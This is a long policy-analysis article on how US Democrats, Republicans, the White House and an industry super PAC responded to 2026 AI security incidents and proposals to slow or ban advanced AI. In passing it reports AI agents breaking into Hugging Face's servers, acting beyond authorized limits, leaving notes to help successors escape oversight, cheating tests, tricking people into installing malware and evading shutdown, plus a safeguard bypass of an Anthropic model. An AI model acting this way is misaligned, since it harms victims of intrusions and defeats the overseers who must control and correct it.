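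Amodei responded to the marketing charge in August by writing that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing," as quoted by Fortune (2026). This changed the subject more than it answered the charge. In the same exchange, David Sacks, whom Trump had asked to help draft a federal preemption law, objected to a new AI regulator on practical grounds that did not depend on whether Amodei was sincere. He called it a "DMV for AI," after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and said it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

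The incidents are better evidence against the marketing theory. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own servers, and outsiders found the agents on the German website. If OpenAI had wanted to advertise how dangerous its models were, it would hardly have kept quiet about DseWiki until Reuters published the story. Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at one of the world's most valuable companies to criticize it. OpenAI also said its first pause had significantly set back its research.

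The executives may still have acted partly out of self-interest. Delaying a stock offering is a sacrifice only if investors are eager to buy, and a company facing weak demand might want to wait anyway. A slowdown that applied to everyone could reduce the danger and also protect the companies already in the lead, so Amodei could believe what he wrote in his essay and still profit from the policy. For Congress, the companies' motives mattered less than whether the rules would bind Anthropic and OpenAI as firmly as their competitors, and whether someone outside the companies would check that they complied.

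## How Democrats moved towards slowing AI development

On August 10, 2026, House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the records an outsider would need to check the companies' accounts of the break-ins, but did not ask either company to slow down. Five weeks later, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for a slowdown. By then, two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban the most advanced AI.

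### The August letters

Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California led the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine House Democrats, about one in seven, signed the letter to OpenAI. The names in *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Greg Casar, 2026) show that all 22 signers of the Anthropic letter were among them. The summary of *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the letters to 51 House Democrats, but 51 is the total number of signatures on the two letters.

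In their letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Greg Casar (2026) published in full, the members asked the company to release its logs of the Hugging Face incident and answer 23 questions by August 24. Many of the questions were about dates, while others were about whether OpenAI could still control its models. The members asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had gone beyond its authorized boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, a victim or the public. They also asked whether any model had left notes to help later models escape oversight. They came closest to asking for a slowdown when they asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself without first putting better guardrails in place.

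Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, signed both letters. In 2024 he had joined the California Democrats who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Now he was treating models that undermine human control as a danger a company had to answer for, though questioning a company is much less than supporting a law like SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, who had led the 2024 veto effort, did not sign.

A third letter that day asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the companies' chief executives. Casar and 18 other Democrats signed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. As members of the minority party, they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" framework for AI, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026).

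Both companies replied to Casar, but neither released its logs, and he could not force them to without a subpoena. On September 2 he called the replies "insufficient" and set a new deadline of September 15, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits.

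### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further than the House members on August 10, when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg telling them to pause development and citing their companies' published safety commitments. On September 3, he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

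Sanders already wanted to slow AI down. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers until the country had national safeguards. According to Converge Digest, the bill's conditions covered workers' jobs, electricity costs, local communities and the environment as well as safety. The September bill would restrict the models themselves, and its central ban would be permanent.

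The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary defines in two ways. The first definition covers any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

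The first definition is much broader than the bill's title suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the definition also covers systems that only match human performance. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that is about as capable as people at most mental work. If Brockman was right, the bill could have outlawed a product already on sale. A court would also have to decide what counts as a "broad range" and how easy a modification has to be.

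The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The review process could amount to licensing if companies needed the agency's approval before a release. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which normally means the government dissolves the company.

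The sponsors' two descriptions of the bill conflict on how it would treat models that can ignore a shutdown command. The summary lists this as an ability the agency would require to be removed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders' office, includes such models among those the bill would ban. Companies would want to know which is right, because several labs had just found models getting around their controls.

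The bill would try to slow developers abroad by making it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. The American ban would not have to wait for other countries to agree.

### Jeffries and the demand to stay in session

Jeffries changed more than Sanders, though so far only in his statements. In December 2024 he said that AI held "great promise" and that guardrails should stop "bad actors" from exploiting it (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). A year later he created a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" (Office of Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). The Lexington Institute's *A Salute to Hakeem Jeffries' Wise AI Stand* praised him for wanting American AI companies to thrive and contrasted him with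 Sanders.

Progressives were less pleased with Hakeem Jeffries, who said in late 2025, while Republicans were trying to override state AI laws, that the issue had not yet been brought to him. Emily Peterson-Cassin of the advocacy group Demand Progress told Common Dreams that this was "not enough." In June 2026, Jeffries was still talking about bipartisan AI regulation at CNBC's CEO summit (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *LEADER JEFFRIES AT CNBC CEO SUMMIT*, 2026).

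On September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Jeffries said on ABC that Congress had to "act urgently" on AI and called for slower development. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, appeared on the same program. In a hostile article, *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, Benson (2026) fairly criticized Jeffries for naming no bill and promising only that Democrats would discuss the subject at a meeting that Tuesday.

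At a news conference the next day, Jeffries said the risks were real whatever Trump thought of them. He wanted Congress to slow AI development somewhat, as some leaders in the field were urging, and he told Johnson to keep the House in session until it had taken decisive action to protect Americans. *AI“将我们全部杀死”警告发酵，杰弗里斯要求放缓AI发展并立即立法* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, called this his most urgent appeal yet on AI regulation. Jeffries's concern had shifted from what bad actors might do with AI to how fast companies were building it.

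Other House Democrats had already started a letter asking Johnson to cancel the recess. Sam Liccardo of California drafted it, with support from George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, according to InternetUA's *Конгресмени-демократи закликали спікера Джонсона скасувати перерву через ШІ* (2026). Raw Story's *House members beg Mike Johnson to cancel lengthy recess* (2026) quotes the letter's warning about the "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence." By September 17, a total of 107 House Democrats had called for canceling the recess, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). That was about half the party's House members, and nearly four times as many as had signed the August letter to OpenAI.

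The letter's wording made it easy to sign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes it as saying that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need for Congress to act. The letter mentioned two bipartisan bills, one giving the government power to shut down dangerous AI systems and one creating national rules, but signers did not have to choose between them or agree to a slowdown. The demand also carried little political risk for Democrats, since Johnson controlled the calendar and was planning to send members home until November 9. If he had agreed, though, Democrats in close races would have lost weeks of campaigning. Johnson said AI legislation would take some time.

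The timing suggests that the warnings from inside the companies affected Jeffries more than the break-ins did. He made his appeal nearly eight weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but only five days after Coxon resigned. The election was also getting closer, and Trump was playing down the danger, which gave Democrats a clear contrast with him.

### Candidates and state legislators

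Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, released an AI platform in October that called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He called AI "the existential crisis of our time," according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). El-Sayed had never served in Congress, so he had no votes there to compare with the platform, but he campaigned on a ban in a state both parties can win.

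After winning his primary in New York, Micah Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He already supported regulation and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that mainly requires disclosure, but he was now calling for federal action. It is unclear from the word "aggressive" whether he would let the government block a model.

On September 3, five Democratic state legislators, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, whom Lasher had beaten, had urged the companies to slow down. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) cited agents that schemed to cheat on tests and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Neither Wiener's SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act limits how fast a company may develop models, so the sponsors were now asking for more than their own laws required.

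### Three Democratic camps

By October, Democrats who wanted to regulate AI fell roughly into three camps.

| Main concern | Examples | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Sanders, Casar, El-Sayed | A ban on superintelligence; Sanders and Casar also want a pause |
| Corporate power, jobs and data centers | Ocasio-Cortez, Ruben Gallego, the Revolving Door Project | A halt to new data centers, public jobs, less industry influence |
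| Workable rules that keep the US ahead | Josh Gottheimer, Liccardo | Standards, testing, audits and transparency |

Many politicians belong to more than one of these groups. In his letter to Johnson, Casar cited both the danger from advanced models and the loss of millions of jobs, and in August he introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina co-sponsored that bill, signed both letters to the companies and co-chaired Jeffries's commission. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona also signed both letters. At an earlier House roundtable, she raised concerns about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran and about AI's energy consumption and effect on the climate, according to the Office of Rep. Min.

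Fear of catastrophe doesn't always lead to support for a ban. Liccardo warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave people under a "dystopian tyranny of AI agents," which is at least as alarming as anything in the Sanders and Casar summary. But Irwin quoted him as listing transparency, evaluation before release, continued testing and outside audits as remedies. Most of these are close to what Anthropic was asking for by July.

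Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called for stricter AI rules than he proposed in his legislation. On August 4 he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" and supported the AI employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement (Gottheimer 2026, *STATEMENT*). A month later he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. Gottheimer may have accepted voluntary guidelines to win a Republican co-sponsor.

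The camps were closest on giving the government a way to stop a dangerous model. Lieu said in July that he was "still freaked out by AI" but also wanted to protect innovation. He and a Republican had introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and the letter to Johnson cited that bill. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs were preparing another bill with an "emergency switch." Outside checks also had wide support. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, and the agency proposed in the Sanders and Casar bill would also monitor them.

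Democrats disagreed about whether a federal AI law should preempt state laws. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the bill that Trahan had written with a Republican because it would do so, and party leaders resented that she had bypassed them. In June, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer had rejected her first draft, saying in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." Cantwell's framework did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, replied that there would be no compromise until she got serious about it. He had a point, because Democrats needed Republican votes to pass any bill.

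They also disagreed about how far to trust the companies. In January, 11 groups led by critics of corporate power had attacked Jeffries for choosing members with close ties to the industry to run his commission. The Revolving Door Project (2026) wrote that Big Tech had "effectively bought favor" with the Trump administration. These groups could see a slowdown that Amodei and Altman helped design as another favor to the companies. Moderates were more likely to see the companies' support as the best chance of passing a law.

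### Whether existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen criticized Democrats' new alarm about AI on September 15 in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*. Under the subheading "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?", they argued that Coxon's warning had set off a "mass panic" and that these were the worst possible conditions for making sound policy. If they were right, Democrats were about to write rules hastily, on the advice of the companies they were supposed to restrain.

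Existing law covers some of what went wrong. Breaking into another company's computers was already a crime, and Sanders and Casar described the incidents as violations of the law in their announcement. In his letters, Casar asked about "potential negligence," a kind of claim courts have handled for centuries. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company over alleged harm to minors, modeling their suit on a consumer-protection case against Meta rather than waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

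Casar answered that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." The comparison leaves out the laws in California and New York, but it is useful because a food truck generally needs a permit before it sells anything, while the laws Wimbish and Dayen would rely on mostly apply after someone has been hurt. Those laws are also hard to apply to AI agents. The main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. No regulator discovered the break-ins, so enforcement would have depended on what the companies and their victims chose to report.

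Lawsuits would do little good after a catastrophe of the kind Coxon described. That is a good reason to regulate models before release, but it doesn't show that Congress must ban superintelligence. The mandatory testing and outside audits that Liccardo proposed would address much of the same problem, provided the tests could detect the danger and someone had the power to act on a bad result.

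## How Republicans divided and the White House changed course

The Trump administration used existing powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three months before Hakeem Jeffries called for slower AI development. In September President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, but by December his officials were agreeing on safety deadlines with six companies. Many Republicans in Congress disagreed with him about the danger, but few had sponsored a bill to reduce it.

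### The June order on frontier models

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models early. He had planned to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, and the White House had already invited top AI executives, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

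Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer can then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

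The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model good at helping to design a biological weapon but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order also has no provision for models that escape their developers' control. Trump signed the order seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The companies' participation is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary for members, repeated the point. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, not their powers under other laws.

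Even a voluntary program was a change for this administration. A law firm's article on Mondaq called the order a "notable departure" for a White House that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former lawyer for Vice President JD Vance, thought the industry had gained little by delaying the order. He wrote that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

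### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were subject to export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic could not provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

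The dispute was over a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the version for general use. Amazon researchers had found that they could make the model find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the department's action the first known use of export controls of its kind. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic had restored both models by July 1.

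Some lawyers call this licensing in practice because the June order asks companies to submit their models for review, and the export controls show what the government can do to a company whose model worries it. An AI service sold over the internet has foreign users from the first day, so a ban on foreign access works as a ban on general release. On the day of Lutnick's letter, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) described a "Commerce Department licensing regime." Lawfare, a legal publication, reached a similar conclusion in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. By then OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government block foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful model.

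The comparison with licensing is fair about the government's power but not about its procedure. A licensing law would normally set out which models need approval, what tests they have to pass and how a company can appeal. Lutnick's letter came after Anthropic had released the models, and it concerned only that company. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies therefore had to guess what would satisfy officials, which gave officials more freedom than most licensing laws would. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which makes it harder to say whether another company with the same flaw would have received the same letter.

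### Trump's "hoax" posts

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a global slowdown, Trump wrote on his social network that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the country had one. He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Both quotations are in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

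Later that day Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX." He compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the full post.

The posts contradict the administration's conduct in June less than they seem to. Trump denied that AI could destroy humanity, but not that it could help people break into computers, which was the subject of both his order and the export controls. He wanted the president to control the companies without new instructions from Congress, and the letter to Anthropic was an example of such control.

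### What other Republicans said

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, answered within hours that "Congress has a job to do." Asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said he saw "some potential consequential risks," and he said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He also asked for a "light touch" and complained that some people always talked about the worst case. Thune had worked on AI legislation for years and once chaired the committee responsible for it (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

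House Speaker Mike Johnson took both sides on regulation within two days. On Monday he said "we may need to do something," but also that guardrails already existed. On Tuesday he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also defended Trump by narrowing the president's claim. As quoted in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), Johnson said Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Few people had predicted that everyone would be dead by then. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, had put the chance of extinction at more than 10%.

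That week more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks from AI seriously. Their remarks differed a good deal:

- Thom Tillis of North Carolina contradicted Trump directly: "It's not a hoax. It's a real thing."
- John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk," that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people.
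- Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not consider the concerns a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier."
- Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America," which is a judgment about voters more than about AI.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology.

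It was rare for so many Republicans to disagree with Trump on the record. But there are roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and the channel did not survey them all, so the number is weak evidence of how common the view was and even weaker evidence of how members would vote. Of the members listed above, only Hawley had a frontier safety bill under discussion that week. Tillis, who was retiring and so had less to fear from Trump, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then turn into law.

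The leaders did not treat AI safety as urgent either. Republican senators had their weekly policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts, and several of them told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso of Wyoming, who counts votes for the Senate Republicans, said he did not see a proposal ready for a vote. The House passed an AI-related bill that week, but it was about electricity costs from data centers.

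### Three bills with sponsors from both parties

Thune was already working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require companies that build frontier models to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, according to Kight and colleagues. The two had moved a related bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, so Thune's interest predated the September panic. Because Thune was majority leader, the bill had a better chance than most.

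But the senators had not published a text by mid-September, and the law's strength would depend on details such as who does the testing and what happens when a model fails. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was helping to write the bill and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed a light-touch approach. Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven votes from outside their party to end debate, and Klobuchar was only one vote. In October Hashim and Irwin thought a deal on the bill was still a long way off.

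Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired Altman's first hearing, had already introduced a bill in 2025. It would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. On September 15, Solender reported on their letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

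Hawley described the bill to Roll Call in milder terms. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it." This was a shrewd way to sell the bill to Republicans who did not want to oppose Trump. It also pointed to weaknesses in the June arrangement, which a later president could cancel and which tested for little besides hacking.

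The third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the most direct response to an agent that escapes human control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to build a way for people to shut down their most powerful models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

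Brad Carson, who co-founded the Public First network, praised the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Moran presented it as moderate, saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should." But the bill includes a shutdown requirement that was in California's SB 1047 but left out of SB 53, and its fines are far larger than California's.

A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its July tests at any time but did not, and the government could not have ordered a shutdown of agents it had not heard about. The bill would help most when a company knows about a danger but does not want to lose money by acting. For a case like Hugging Face, the bill would also need a strict duty to report incidents to the department.

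In October Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue." His support for the idea doesn't necessarily mean he supports this bill. He also endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, whose lead Republican sponsor is Jay Obernolte of California.

| Republican | Earlier record on AI | What he supported in autumn 2026 |
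|---|---|---|
| John Thune | Sponsored an AI accountability bill with Klobuchar in the previous Congress | A federal frontier bill, still unpublished in September |
| Ted Cruz | Led the 2025 Senate moratorium on state AI laws | Thune's bill, if Democrats agreed |
| Josh Hawley | Opposed the moratorium | Federal testing of advanced AI |
| Thom Tillis | Cast the only vote to keep the moratorium | Industry rules first, with some made law later |
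| John Kennedy | Asked witnesses in 2023 to assume that AI might kill everyone | Named no bill |
| Nathaniel Moran | Voted for the House tax package that contained the moratorium | The AI Kill Switch Act |
| Brett Guthrie | Chaired the committee that wrote the House moratorium | A kill switch and parts of the FRONTIER Act |

Guthrie's change looks like the largest. In 2025 his committee wrote the House moratorium, and now he wanted a power to shut models down. He had not yet moved a bill, so only his stated position had changed. Moran went further by sponsoring a bill, although his vote for the tax package is weak evidence of his earlier view of AI.

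Cruz is harder to place because working on a bill about catastrophic risk was new for him, but he had wanted federal policy to override state law all along. A frontier bill that did so could give him most of what he failed to get in 2025. Until the text was public, nobody outside the talks could tell whether he had accepted real duties for the companies or had found a more acceptable way to stop states from regulating AI. Hawley's position had changed least, although the break-ins gave him a stronger argument for it.

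### The case against a new law

Republicans who opposed new rules most often cited China. Johnson said the country could not have a "moratorium on the development of AI" because it would lose its edge. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to impede AI. This is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, whose pause would bind only American developers, but a much weaker one to the bills from Thune, Hawley and Moran, none of which proposed a pause. The administration itself had cut off every foreign customer from Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks, which helped foreign competitors more than a testing program would.

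Their second concern was growth. On CNN Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation," and Trump expected AI and data centers to become a bigger economic engine than oil or the internet. Trump complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were so hard to get in the United States. That complaint has little to do with safety tests, though it may be a good reason to issue building permits faster. A better argument is that small companies can't afford the testing and lawyers that a company with thousands of employees can. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, was founding a caucus with a Virginia Democrat to give small AI businesses a say in any federal framework. Whether the kill switch bill would burden small companies depends on rules that the cybersecurity agency has yet to write.

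Many Republicans also distrusted the people raising the alarm. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the story, although a company that asks for rules against its own interest may believe it needs them. Johnson found the timing suspicious, saying "We've all seen this movie before" and pointing out that the election was 49 days away. Amodei's essay and the resignations from Anthropic did come at the height of the campaign, but the break-ins had happened by July, when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

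Johnson's distrust of the companies is at odds with his proposal to let them police themselves. If they exaggerate dangers when it suits them, they could also play dangers down. Hawley distrusted the companies too and concluded that the government should do the testing. Johnson had a better point when he said, "Congress is not the expert on this subject." He told a podcast that he had never used a chatbot. But Congress usually hands the details of technical subjects to an agency, as both the kill switch bill and Hawley's would.

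Trump's remark about existing criminal and regulatory power gave Republicans a more practical argument. The government had shown in June that it could use export controls to stop a model without a new law, and it could prosecute people who used AI to break into computers. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are better suited to a model that foreign hackers might misuse than to one that misbehaves inside an American laboratory before anyone outside has access to it, as OpenAI's models did.

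### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 15 Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" the leaders of AI companies to the White House. On September 29 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding." The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

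On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now preferred to call "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main funders of Leading the Future. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

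The White House AI task force had two aims that could easily conflict. It had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and was also supposed to prevent "overregulation," according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), a news agency report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

The task force's first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." The warning addressed a real problem, since OpenAI had kept quiet about the agents on a German website until September. However, it did not specify a reporting deadline or the consequences of missing it.

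The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, so the 120 days would end in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other research with both peaceful and military uses, and risks in "model control and accountability," as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Michael was to build a system for the companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

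The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the six companies met and agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract, even if no audit has been done.

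The accord goes further than California's SB 53 by calling for an outside auditor. But unlike SB 53, it has no penalties, and each company chooses its own auditor.

The White House had clearly changed its position since September 14 on whether the danger was real. It put the director of national intelligence in charge of the subject and asked its science advisers about "model control," which it would have had no reason to do if it believed loss of control was a hoax. Its position on who should decide the response had not changed. The task force answers to Trump and was not planning any laws, and the companies largely check themselves, which is close to what Johnson had recommended. The administration had forced a company to withdraw a frontier model only once in 2026, with its June letter to Anthropic, before any of the summer's break-ins were public.

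## How the industry's super PAC lost donors and changed whom it backed

In June 2026, Leading the Future finished an $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores, whose New York law regulates AI companies. The network then lost a promised $25 million, and its opponents began using its support against the candidates it backed. By mid-October, it had spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would demand much more of AI companies than Bores's law does. It was still asking Congress for the national law it had sought in 2025, which would replace the states' separate rules.

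### A quarter without donations

Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, according to the filing that Hashim and Irwin examined. Building the Future, a super PAC the network had set up to support data centers, also reported none. Building the Future then spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, so it must have received money after the reporting period ended on September 30.

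Donations had already stopped in the spring, before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done at Hugging Face, so the quarter without donations was probably not a reaction to the summer's break-ins. In the autumn the network learned that one of its two pairs of main donors would not give again.

Greg and Anna Brockman originally promised $50 million, according to the super PAC, but gave half of it (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). On September 30, *The New York Times* reported that they would not give the rest. Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans for a second gift and complained of "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October the press was still repeating the network's claim to have raised more than $140 million. If that total included the Brockmans'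 whole promise, the network will not receive $25 million of it.

Ron Conway's reversal involved much less money. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico in October that Conway regretted giving to the network. Conway's $500,000 was less than 1% of what the network's super PACs had received, but he is a major Democratic donor, and his name had helped the network look bipartisan. He had also broken with the crypto group Fairshake in 2024. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves.

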